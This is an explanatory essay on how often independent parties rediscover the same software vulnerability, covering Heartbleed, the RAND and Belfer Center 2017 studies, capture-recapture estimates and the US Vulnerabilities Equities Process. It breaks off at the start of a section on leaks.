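# How often independent parties find the same software vulnerability, and whether that shows vulnerabilities are sparse or dense

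## What a rediscovery rate can show about the number of vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not allow, such as hand over passwords or run a stranger's code. Software companies, independent researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies all look for vulnerabilities, often in the same programs, because so much of the world runs the same browsers, phones and servers. Until someone publicly releases a fix, a vulnerability is a zero-day. Working code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities is an exploit. Rediscovery happens when a second, independent party finds a vulnerability that somebody else has already found. (The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calls this a collision.)

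The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program that thousands of large companies relied on. The flaw let outsiders read private parts of a server's memory. A German graduate student who volunteered on the project introduced it by mistake in 2011. *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) reports that the flaw was found around 21 March 2014 and that Neel Mehta of Google reported it on 1 April. *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014), written for the Finnish agency that received the security company Codenomicon's report, confirms that Codenomicon found the flaw independently on 3 April, while building new features for its test tools. The two finds came about two weeks apart, after years in which nobody had noticed the flaw.

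A rediscovery rate is the share of a given set of vulnerabilities that someone else also finds within a given time. It measures how common rediscovery is, which a single case cannot show. The rate depends on which vulnerabilities are in the set and how much time is allowed. Published rates range from about 6 percent a year, in a RAND study, to between 11 and 22 percent for most of the software examined in *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

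### Sparse or dense

Much of the interest in rediscovery rates comes from the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. They are sparse if they are few enough that finding and fixing them noticeably reduces what attackers can use, and dense if they are so numerous that an attacker who loses one can readily find another. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (May 2014), Schneier argued that the choice between fixing flaws and keeping them for espionage depends on which is true. He reasoned that if vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix takes something away from criminals and foreign governments. If they are dense, American and Chinese agencies will mostly find different flaws, and fixing the ones the Americans find will do little to reduce the number the Chinese can use.

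That second step links the number of vulnerabilities to how often finders overlap, which is why a rediscovery rate looks like evidence about density. Schneier himself thought vulnerabilities were plentiful but still expected rediscovery, because some are much easier to find than others. He thought that when one person finds a flaw, another probably soon will or recently has, and gave Heartbleed as an example. He concluded that governments should lean towards disclosure even though the supply of vulnerabilities is large.

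Dan Geer, the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, took the opposite view of how many vulnerabilities there are. In *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014), a mailing-list post that reproduces part of a speech he gave that August, he proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at ten times any competing bid and publish them all. High prices would draw more people into the search, and publication would wipe out adversaries' stockpiles of vulnerabilities or exploits kept secret for later use. Geer said the plan would work if flaws are sparse "or even merely numerous", but if they are dense, it would only add repair work for software makers and costs for taxpayers. He believed they were scarce enough, though he offered no measurement.

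Geer's plan also depends on rediscovery. He argued that if a seller refused to deal with Americans, somebody else, helped by automated tools, would find the same flaw and sell it to them, so the holdout should sell quickly. This argument requires searchers to keep finding the same flaws, which scarcity alone would not ensure.

Whether vulnerabilities are sparse depends on the software. Robert Graham, writing on the blog of his firm Errata Security in 2016, thought the choice between sparse and dense too narrow. In a program that many people have studied hard, such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, vulnerabilities are sparse and each repair matters. But the world's total stock of code is vast and changes faster than anyone can inspect it, so finding a bug in some random internet-connected gadget does not noticeably reduce the total. Geer (2019) supposed that programmers and their tools write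 100 billion new lines of code a year, with 40 flaws per thousand lines, and that one flaw in a hundred is a vulnerability. That makes 40 million new vulnerabilities a year, compared with 14,714 entries in the main public catalogue for 2017. The inputs are guesses, but Graham's point would hold even if they were ten times too high.

### Rescorla's doubt and Ozment's reply

Ross Anderson made this argument before Schneier's essay, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a program with a million bugs, in which a lone attacker finds one bug in a year and a well-funded defender finds 100,000. The defender still has only a 10 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The testing hours Anderson assumed actually give the defender about 10,000 bugs and a 1 percent chance.) Anderson started from an assumed number of bugs and derived a small overlap.

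Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used similar reasoning in 2004 to question the whole business of hunting for flaws. Publishing a flaw and its fix has a cost, because attackers learn of the flaw while many machines remain unrepaired. Call that cost C_pub. If the finder stays silent, the cost arises only if an attacker finds the flaw independently, in which case there is an additional cost, C_priv, from the period of secret attacks. With p_r as the probability of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected damage only when

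p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do as much harm as public ones, disclosure passes Rescorla's test only when p_r, the probability of rediscovery, exceeds one half. Rescorla made the test easier for disclosure to pass by treating every rediscoverer as an attacker.

Rescorla had no direct data on rediscovery, so he inferred p_r, the chance that a given flaw is ever rediscovered, from the size of the pool. He assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. On that assumption, p_r cannot exceed the share of all flaws that people find during the program's life. If searching depleted the pool, discoveries should become rarer as a program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in public records for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no reliable trend. Analysing the whole data set together, which exaggerates depletion,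 gave a half-life of about 2.5 years at best. That corresponds to a hazard (the yearly rate at which others find vulnerabilities that are still secret) of about 0.28, or roughly a one-in-four chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year. But the data were also consistent with no depletion, in which case p_r would be close to zero.

This argument has two weak points. Rescorla could not measure how much effort people put into searching, so a steady flow of finds might come from more and more people searching a shrinking pool. He also assumed that vulnerabilities are found in random order. A critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not received enough study. In the paper itself, Rescorla concedes that a few obvious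 flaws probably do get rediscovered, alongside a large remainder that searching hardly touches.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Andy Ozment (2005) examined whether the pool of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD was being depleted. The operating system's public code archive let him date when each flaw was introduced and repaired. He fitted ten statistical models to monthly counts of flaws, and two of them suggested that the pool was shrinking. With more data, Ozment and Schechter found in *Milk or Wine* that the decline was real, but that it started later and was slower than the first analysis had suggested. Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and report that both became less vulnerable. This supports Graham's claim about well-studied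 programs.

Ozment measured rediscovery using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which sometimes credit several people with the same flaw. He counted a case only if a public report or correspondence with a finder confirmed that the finds were independent. Of 182 vulnerabilities with a credited reporter, 14 (7.69 percent) had two or three independent reporters.

That number is not a yearly rate, because the window for rediscovery closed when Microsoft released its patch, which took between 43 and 758 days in the 14 cases. The true rate may be higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter and attackers who found the same flaws had no reason to report them. It could also be lower if some pairs of finders reported different flaws that Microsoft treated as one. The rate also excludes 106 vulnerabilities for which the bulletins named no reporter, and including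 them would lower it to about 5 percent. Ozment still showed that rediscovery is too common to treat as zero. He did not show that the pool of vulnerabilities is small, because some rediscovery would also occur if, as Rescorla suggested, there were a few obvious flaws and many more that nobody had found.

### From an overlap to a total

Is there a way to get from an overlap to a count? Biologists have one, called capture-recapture, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested borrowing it. To count the frogs in a pond, catch some, mark them and let them go. A week later, catch a second batch and see how many carry a mark. If the marked frogs have mixed back in, their share of the second batch should match their share of the pond. With n1 frogs in the first batch, n2 in the second and m in both, the total N is about

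N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

In Geer's example, the first catch has 41 frogs and the second has 62, of which six are marked, so the estimated population is about 424. For small samples he recommends a corrected formula, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377.

For software, the two catches are the lists of flaws that two parties find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each party finds 100. Each flaw on the first list has a one-in-ten chance of being on the second, so the lists have about 10 flaws in common, and 100 × 100 / 10 gives the correct total of 1,000.

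If the program instead has 10,000 flaws and each party again finds 100, they will share one on average, and the formula correctly gives 10,000 from that overlap. But the estimate is now sensitive to chance. More than a third of the time, the parties would share no flaws and the formula would have no finite answer. If they happened to share two, the estimate would halve to 5,000.

These cases also show why a rediscovery rate alone isn't enough to calculate the total number of flaws. When all flaws are equally easy to find, the rate is the fraction of all flaws that the second party found. A rate of 1 percent could mean that it found 100 flaws out of 10,000, or 2 out of 200. Calculating the total from the rate requires knowing how many flaws the second party found, and outsiders don't know that number when the second party is a foreign intelligence service.

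Real flaws differ enormously in how hard they are to find, and this distorts the estimate much more. Suppose again that there are 10,000 flaws, but 50 are easy and each party has a 0.9 probability of finding any one of them, while the other 9,950 are hard and the probability is 0.005. Each party finds about 45 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, 95 in all. On average, both parties find 40.5 of the same easy flaws (50 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.25 of the same hard ones (9,950 × 0.005 × 0.005), or about 41 in total. The formula then gives about 220 flaws, which is too low by a factor of 45.

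This population looks dense by count, since about 9,850 flaws remain even if the maker fixes everything that either party found. Yet those repairs nearly halve the number of flaws a third searcher of the same ability would find, from 95 to about 50. A second round of repairs would achieve far less, because hardly any easy flaws would be left. Schneier's two claims, that flaws are plentiful and that finders tend to hit the same ones, can both be true in a population like this.

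The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a program has only 100 flaws, 50 in the code that handles images and 50 in the code that handles passwords. One party searches only the image code and the other only the password code, and each finds 40 flaws, with no overlap. The plain formula divides by zero, and Geer's corrected version gives 1,680. The flaws are sparse even though the rediscovery rate is zero, because the two parties have together found 80 of the 100, and fixing those would leave attackers with only 20.

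An estimate of the total number of flaws based on overlap is accurate when the two parties' chances of finding each flaw are uncorrelated. If p is one party's chance of finding a particular flaw and q is the other's, the expected overlap is the sum of p × q over all flaws. This sum is larger when both parties find the same flaws easy, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high when each party tends to find flaws that the other misses.

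Inferring the number of vulnerabilities from a rediscovery rate requires that all flaws be equally easy to find, or at least that the parties' searches not favour the same ones. Even parties with no contact can converge on the same flaws, and Ozment listed several reasons: they use similar tools, the security-critical part of a product may be small, and a newly described type of flaw prompts people to look for more instances of it. For example, people published 22 separate vulnerabilities in graphics libraries between August and October 2004, after file-processing code became a popular target. Using the same AI model is a more recent reason for searches to overlap.

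The inference also holds only if the set of flaws stays the same between the two searches. Software makers patch the flaws people find and introduce others when they add code. If half of the 1,000 equally findable flaws are replaced by new ones before the second party starts, the overlap drops from 10 to 5 and the estimate doubles to 2,000, although the program never had more than 1,000 flaws at once.

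Even counting the overlap takes judgement. Jonathan Spring's *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing (feeding a program masses of malformed input until it crashes), partly because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Spring instead argues from theory that vulnerabilities are dense. No general procedure can list every vulnerable state of an arbitrary program, since it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. This is a good reason never to declare a list complete, but a weaker reason to think that any particular program has an endless supply of vulnerabilities. It also leaves open how many of the remaining flaws an attacker could find with a realistic budget.

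A low rediscovery rate is equally consistent with a program that has many flaws, one that has a few flaws that are all hard to find, and one whose searchers look in different places. A high rate shows that searchers keep finding the same flaws, which may be most of those that exist or only the ones that are easy to find. The rate alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Geer suggested having three or more independent teams search the same target, and he passed on advice from a 1993 study of design reviews to sort flaws by difficulty and estimate the size of each group separately. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had applied such methods to zero-days.

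The total number of vulnerabilities may not matter much to someone deciding what to do about a single flaw. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, ties the value of a bug report partly to the probability that attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it. An average rediscovery rate is a rough guide to that probability, because flaws differ in how easy they are to find. In the population of 50 easy and 9,950 hard flaws, the second party finds 43 percent of the flaws the first party finds, but its chance of finding any particular flaw is 90 percent for an easy one and 0.5 percent for a hard one.

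## Two measurements from 2017 and why they differ

Two teams published measurements of rediscovery in 2017. RAND put the rate at 5.76 percent a year for a private stockpile of exploits, while the Belfer Center's revised figure was 12.7 percent for flaws reported to software makers. The teams counted different things, so the gap doesn't show that they disagree about how often searchers find the same flaw. RAND's own tables also yield rates as high as the Belfer Center's.

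### Exploits from a private stockpile

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed 207 exploits from a private research group under the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the collection served as a stand-in for what a capable state might hold. It spanned 2002 to 2016 and covered products from 64 vendors, with 55 exploits for Microsoft software and 39 for Linux. Another 20 to 30 exploits were too sensitive to include.

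An exploit's birth date was the day a BUSBY researcher found the vulnerability and decided it was worth exploiting. The exploit died when an outsider found the vulnerability and made it public. If it relied on several vulnerabilities, it died when the first of them was made public. Three analysts looked for these deaths in public databases, mailing lists and the wider web, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability. They counted a vulnerability as dead even if someone had only mentioned it on a mailing list as an ordinary bug, without realising that it was a security problem. They could rarely check by testing the exploit against current software, because they usually lacked permission.

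By March 2016, outsiders had exposed the flaws behind 75 of the 207 exploits, 69 through a security patch and six through public discussion without a patch. BUSBY had disclosed eight more itself. Ablon and Bogart count all 83 in their 40 percent collision rate over the full 14 years, although only the 75 (36 percent) are rediscoveries. Most of the flaws also had far less than 14 years to be exposed, because BUSBY kept finding new ones throughout the period. Of the other 124 flaws, 66 were still secret and present in current software, 13 were in products that nobody maintained any more, 21 could no longer be exploited in current versions after vendors rewrote the code, and 24 had an uncertain status.

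Ablon and Bogart estimated how long an exploit lasts using only the 127 that had a known birth date and were either still alive or exposed by outsiders. Half of these were still alive when the data ended, so they could not simply average the lifetimes and fitted a curve that assumes a constant hazard. The fitted hazard was 0.145 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits died within about a year and a half, and half within about five years.

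### Three yearly rates from the same exploits

The 5.76 percent figure comes from a separate calculation. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that goes through its stockpile once a year and throws out every exploit that has become public. They calculated the share of the stockpile thrown out each year and took the median across the years. The standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median, so the share varied a great deal from year to year. With a clear-out every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent.

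A table in the study's appendix shows that, in the median year, exploits known to be alive in current software made up slightly less than half of the holding. Another 11.5 percent affected unmaintained products, 17.5 percent were of unknown status, and others were for code that vendors had since rewritten. All of these count in the denominator, although outsiders have little reason to look for flaws in abandoned software. Yearly clear-outs also leave the long-lived exploits behind, so the holding accumulates old flaws that outsiders have had years to find.

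The 127 exploits in the survival analysis give a much higher rate. Outsiders exposed 26 of them within a year of birth. After adjusting for exploits too recent to have a full year of data, Ablon and Bogart estimate that 79 percent survived the first year, which means that about 21 percent died. The fitted hazard gives a figure in between. If the hazard is a constant 0.145, the chance of dying within any one year is

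1 − e^(−0.145) ≈ 0.135, or 13.5 percent.

So the same study supports yearly rates of about 6, 13.5 and 21 percent. The lowest applies to a mixed stockpile of all ages, and the highest to an exploit that someone has just begun to develop for a flaw in maintained software.

The two higher rates may be too high for the whole stockpile. The 127 exploits exclude those in unmaintained or rewritten code and those of uncertain status, many of which outsiders may never have found. They also exclude the 20 to 30 sensitive exploits, and an exploit still in use has probably not been exposed. Another omission makes the rates lower. BUSBY had bought the vulnerabilities behind nine exploits from outside researchers, and seven of those exploits died, after an average of 521 days. The survival analysis excludes them because they had no recorded birth date.

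Deaths were most common in the first year. Of the 96 exploits still under observation at the start of their second year, ten died during it, and eight of 79 died in the third. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce this pattern, because outsiders would find the easy ones early and leave the hard ones. But the numbers are small, and Ablon and Bogart judged the risk of death to be roughly constant within the margin of error. They also found no statistically significant difference in survival by type of flaw, platform, type of attack or whether the source code was public.

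The 0.87 percent is a median across 90-day windows, not the chance that a given exploit dies within 90 days. Under the fitted hazard for the 127 exploits, that chance is about 3.5 percent. Deaths came in clumps, and a median gives little weight to the few windows in which many exploits died. With 30-day windows the median falls to zero because at least half of them had no deaths, even though exploits died in other windows.

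### Duplicate reports to software makers

Herr and colleagues used software projects' records of reported flaws. After someone reports a vulnerability, other people may find and report it too before the fix comes out. The team counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if the project credited two parties with finding it independently or had merged reports of it from different people. For example, a contributor known as SkyLined reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011, and a Microsoft researcher reported the same flaw 11 days later. Each rediscovered vulnerability counted once, even one that had 11 duplicates. The sample covered only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where it also included medium ones.

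| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | With a duplicate | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Chrome accounts for two-thirds of the sample, so the total mostly reflects one browser. The OpenSSL rate is unreliable because the project kept few records of duplicates. Neel Mehta is the only finder listed in its records for Heartbleed, so the count omits the best-known rediscovery.

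As with Ozment's Microsoft data, counting has to stop once a fix is public, because reporting the flaw again then brings little credit or reward, and anyone who does report it might have learned of it from the fix. The records can therefore include a rediscovery only if it happens between the first report and the fix. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this interval could be as short as seven days in open-source projects. A flaw fixed in a week can be reported a second time only during that week, but it counts in the denominator the same as a flaw that stayed open for months.

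For that reason the percentages in the table are not true yearly rates, although Herr and colleagues describe them as rediscovery within a year. Three months after the first report, the rate had reached 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android, and it rose little after that. Some of this levelling off probably happened because the count ended when a fix came out, so it doesn't show that people had stopped finding the flaws.

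The records also miss what criminals and spies find. But some duplicates may not be independent, since researchers watch one another's work and flock to areas where someone has just had success. In Chrome, more duplicates arrived in the first week than in any later period, which may reflect this. However, only 20 of the 77 Android rediscoveries came in the same month as the original report, and Herr and colleagues take the longer delays as evidence that many were independent.

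### What the Belfer Center team corrected

The October 2017 figures replaced an earlier set. In July, Herr and Schneier reported a rate of 15 to 20 percent a year in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (2017), based on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. Six days later, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they acknowledged two mistakes.

One was in the Chrome data. Google runs an automated fuzzing system called ClusterFuzz, which files its own reports when it finds a flaw. Many of the entries marked as duplicates in Chrome's public bug tracker were repeat reports of a flaw by ClusterFuzz or by the same person. The team went through the duplicates by hand, kept only flaws in the stable version that most people use, and required two different reporters. They still counted flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider, which is reasonable, since attackers can use similar tools.

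The other mistake was a claim about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The July abstract, which Schneier (2017) reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, suggested that rediscovery of vulnerabilities the US government keeps secret might account for up to one-third of all zero-days detected in use each year. The team got this figure by applying their rediscovery rates to an outside estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 vulnerabilities. Herr and Schneier withdrew the claim, calling it a thought experiment at best, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows what kinds of vulnerabilities they keep.

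The Chrome figure changed again after the correction. That summer, Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented slides at the Black Hat security conference showing 108 duplicates among 1,739 vulnerabilities, or 6.2 percent. By October the sample had grown by only 59 vulnerabilities, but the number with duplicates had risen to 195. Herr and colleagues also cite an average rediscovery rate for Chrome of 4.6 percent from Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's 2013 study of the Chrome and Firefox reward programs. Estimates for Chrome alone thus differ by more than a factor of two, about as much as the headline figures from RAND and the Belfer Center.

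### How much of the gap is real

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First finder | A private group that builds exploits for secret use | Anyone who reported the flaw, including the vendor's own staff and tools |
| Second finder | Any outsider who made the flaw public | Anyone else who reported the flaw before the fix |
| Flaws | Those judged worth turning into exploits, in products from 64 vendors | Mostly high and critical flaws in four open-source projects |
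| Time window | One year at a time | From the first report to the public fix |
| Denominator | The whole stockpile that year, including exploits for unmaintained or rewritten code | All reported flaws in the sample |
| Headline rate | 5.76% (median year) | 12.7% (all years together) |

Definitions alone could explain the gap between 5.76 and 12.7 percent. Restricting RAND's data to the 127 exploits in the survival analysis raises the yearly rate to 13.5 percent, or 21 percent in the first year. Both figures fall within the range that Herr and colleagues found for Chrome, Firefox and Android. The headline rates therefore don't show that outsiders rediscover a spy agency's exploits less often than they rediscover ordinary reported bugs.

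A gap remains over shorter periods. The fitted hazard implies that outsiders expose about 3.5 percent of BUSBY's exploits within 90 days, compared with three-month rates of 9.5 percent for Chrome and 20.2 percent for Android. Part of the gap arises because the two teams dated the second find differently. Herr and colleagues used the date the second finder reported the flaw, while Ablon and Bogart used the date the flaw became public, which is often when the patch comes out. A patch can take months or longer, as Ozment's Microsoft cases showed. If an outsider reported one of BUSBY's flaws ten days after BUSBY found it, the exploit could therefore still count as alive months later.

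There are also reasons to expect a real difference. BUSBY kept only flaws that it thought it could turn into working exploits, and the most serious flaws may be harder to find. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay outsiders to report flaws, gave Herr and colleagues rediscovery rates for the top three of its five severity categories: 16.9 percent for the most severe, 28.1 percent for the next and 25.8 percent for the third. People who report bugs to the same project also resemble one another more than they resemble BUSBY. They often use the same automated tools and respond to the same rewards, while Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers use different methods and look for different flaws. All the Belfer Center's data came from open-source projects, but this is a less likely explanation because BUSBY's exploits for open and closed software survived about equally well.

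Outsiders probably find operational exploits somewhat less often than they find reported bugs, but the two studies can't show how much less often. Measuring the difference would require knowing when outsiders first found each of BUSBY's flaws, and the public record usually shows only when they disclosed it.

Neither study measured how much two secret stockpiles overlap. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's holdings with an adversary's but couldn't get the data, so they used public discoveries instead, which they said relied on a weak assumption. They thought the overlap between two secret groups could be higher, because both might use similar methods. It could also be lower, because a group that already has a few exploits for a target has little need to look for more.

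### Dense, or very hard to find

Ablon and Bogart took the small overlap as a sign that vulnerabilities may be dense, very hard to find, or both. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the 5.76 percent figure understates the overlap, since outsiders exposed about half of the 127 exploits within five years. Rescorla had thought the chance of rediscovery might be close to zero, but it clearly isn't for flaws like these.

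A low rate can also mean that earlier searchers have removed most of the easy flaws, so later searchers are less likely to find the same ones. Moussouris and Siegel (2015), in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, simulated attackers and defenders searching the same software and got an overlap of 9 percent when the software was young but only 0.8 percent once it had been hardened. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* reports evidence consistent with this from Chromium and Firefox. It used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them makes it harder for attackers to find vulnerabilities in those browsers.

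## The dispute over what governments should keep secret

A government agency that finds a vulnerability can keep it secret and use it to break into the devices of spies, criminals or foreign officials. Or it can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, including those targets. In the United States, agencies make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. Officials in Washington use "equities" to mean the interests each agency has at stake.

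The government kept the VEP secret until Heartbleed. In April 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about that flaw for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied it and revealed the VEP to show that officials would have reported such a serious flaw. But agencies failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told the newsletter that the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found in those years but didn't bring them to the National Security Council.

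### Who decides, and by what criteria

An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends keeping the flaw secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, and they have five days to say how disclosure would affect their work. If they disagree, a review board votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. When the board votes to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. When it votes for secrecy, it reviews the decision every year, or sooner if the government learns that someone else is exploiting the flaw. The board can also restrict agencies' use of a flaw, or warn only selected organisations.

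The White House's revised charter, published in November 2017, makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The criteria cover defence; intelligence and police operations; commercial interests; and relations with other countries. Under defence, reviewers must consider how widely the product is used, how much damage an attacker could do, and how likely hostile parties are to discover the flaw or acquire knowledge of it. The last criterion covers theft and purchase as well as rediscovery. The charter sets no threshold for this likelihood and gives no method for estimating it.

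Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that a reliable method exists. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from flaws in its own code, because other companies build that code into medical devices and banking machines without Microsoft's knowledge.

### A stockpile of 100 flaws

The decision can still be written as a comparison. Let V be the value of the intelligence that a flaw yields over some period, p the chance that someone else finds it in that period, and H the harm they could then do. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if

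V > p × H.

At RAND's headline rediscovery rate of 5.76 percent a year, a flaw is worth keeping for a year unless the possible harm is more than about 17 times the intelligence value. At 13.5 percent, the rate implied by RAND's survival curve for exploits in maintained software, the limit falls to about seven times. The choice of rate changes the decision only for flaws whose possible harm is between about seven and 17 times their intelligence value. A flaw in hospital equipment that no foreign target uses is not worth keeping at either rate, because it has no intelligence value.

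Suppose an agency keeps 100 flaws secret and adds none. If others find 5.76 percent of the remaining flaws each year, they find about 6 in the first year and 26 within five years (100 × (1 − 0.9424⁵)). At 13.5 percent, they find 13 or 14 in the first year and 52 within five. Most of these discoveries would not lead to attacks. RAND counted flaws that outsiders made public, usually through a patch, which ends the agency's access but protects everyone who installs it. But RAND could not count the discoveries that do the harm, which are those that other governments or criminals kept to themselves.

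The Belfer Center's 12.7 percent shouldn't be extended in the same way, because it is not a yearly rate. Counting stopped when each fix came out. A flaw that an agency keeps secret may have no fix for years, which gives others longer to find it, so the true five-year figure could be higher than the 49 flaws that repeating 12.7 percent every year would give. It could also be lower, since duplicates tended to come early, and the Belfer data can't show which is the case.

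### What the rates imply for policy

The Belfer Center team took the high rates it found as a reason for agencies to keep fewer flaws secret. In CyberScoop's *Study*, a July 2017 news report, Trey Herr argued that agencies should either do so or face closer scrutiny of the flaws they keep. His strongest argument is that the whole world runs the same programs, so a foreign service or criminal who finds a flaw the NSA has kept secret can use it against Americans. Herr added that even ten more zero-days a year would be a serious problem. The team corrected its figures in October but still called for a more rigorous assessment of the downsides of secrecy.

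Ablon and Bogart thought their RAND figures could support either choice. If an adversary probably doesn't know of a flaw, disclosing it gives up an advantage and protects few people. But someone who considers the possible harm severe enough could argue that any real chance of rediscovery justifies immediate disclosure. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, drew a firmer conclusion from the same study. He argued that if rediscovery is rare and flaws stay secret for years, an honestly run VEP would seldom lead to disclosure, so a low disclosure rate would not prove that spy agencies controlled it. This is a fair point about what critics can infer from low disclosure, but Clary relied on the lowest yearly and 90-day rediscovery rates that RAND's data yield.

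Dave Aitel, then head of the security firm Immunity, and Matt Tait, a former analyst at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, rejected using the VEP to settle such questions. In a 2016 article, *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, they called the process "ill-equipped" for what they saw as complex technical and operational problems. They also saw no clear evidence that the zero-days Russia and China use overlap with those of US agencies. When the Belfer figures appeared, Aitel objected that many of the flaws seemed to have been found by fuzzing, a fairly basic technique, and that what bug hunters find is a poor guide to what an adversary finds. He told CyberScoop that measuring the real overlap would require a security clearance from all three countries.

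He is right about the measurement, but this also weakens his own side's case, because if nobody can measure the overlap between secret stockpiles, the lack of evidence for it is no reason to think it is small. An agency that keeps a flaw secret still assumes some value of p, whether or not a committee writes it down.

In a 2017 column for USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, Dan Geer and the cryptographer Jon Callas asked whose software a flaw endangers. They imagined each country's hacking tools as a circle in a Venn diagram. If the circles mostly overlap, publishing the shared flaws disarms every country. If they barely overlap, whether to disclose a flaw depends on who runs the software, and disclosing flaws in programs that only a country's opponents use is "an act of unilateral disarmament". Geer and Callas suspected that more than half of the code each country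 depends on is unique to it, though they had no data. They still thought it intelligent for a country to disclose a flaw that it knows someone else has. This is a narrower case for disclosure than Geer's 2014 plan to buy and publish every vulnerability.

### Why density matters separately

So far H has stood for all the harm an adversary could do with a flaw. Disclosure prevents less than that if the adversary has another flaw to use instead. If S is the harm it could do with the substitute, the expected harm that disclosure prevents is

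p × (H − S).

When flaws are dense, S is almost as large as H, so disclosing one flaw protects little even if p is high. In the earlier population of 50 easy flaws and 9,950 hard ones, a second searcher has a 90 percent chance of finding any particular easy flaw, but fixing that flaw reduces the number the searcher can expect to find only from about 95 to 94. When flaws are sparse, S may be close to zero, and disclosure can be worthwhile even at a low rediscovery rate.

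How easily an attacker can find a substitute also depends on the attacker's skill. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence service can often combine several weak flaws into a working exploit, while a less capable group may have to wait for a single flaw that gives it access. Usable vulnerabilities in the same program can therefore be dense for a foreign spy agency and sparse for a criminal gang, so fixing one protects users more against the gang.

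If vulnerabilities are dense, an agency also loses less by disclosing one, since it can find a replacement. In *When Should the Government Disclose "Stockpiled" Vulnerabilities?*, the computer scientist Matt Blaze based a proposal on this. He compared RAND's rate with the Belfer team's higher first estimates and concluded that no single factor predicts whether someone will rediscover a flaw. There were also no data on how often rediscovered flaws are used in attacks. But he was certain that vulnerabilities are plentiful and that finding them is mostly a matter of resources. He therefore proposed that agencies report most flaws fairly quickly and get enough money to keep finding new ones, so that more hacking would give software makers more flaws to fix.

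An advantage of Blaze's plan is that it doesn't require an accurate value of p. But it works best where flaws are dense, and there each fix does the least to hinder a capable adversary. In a well-studied program with few flaws left, the fixes would protect people more, but the agencies would have more trouble finding new flaws to replace the fixed ones.

### Losing secrets through leaks

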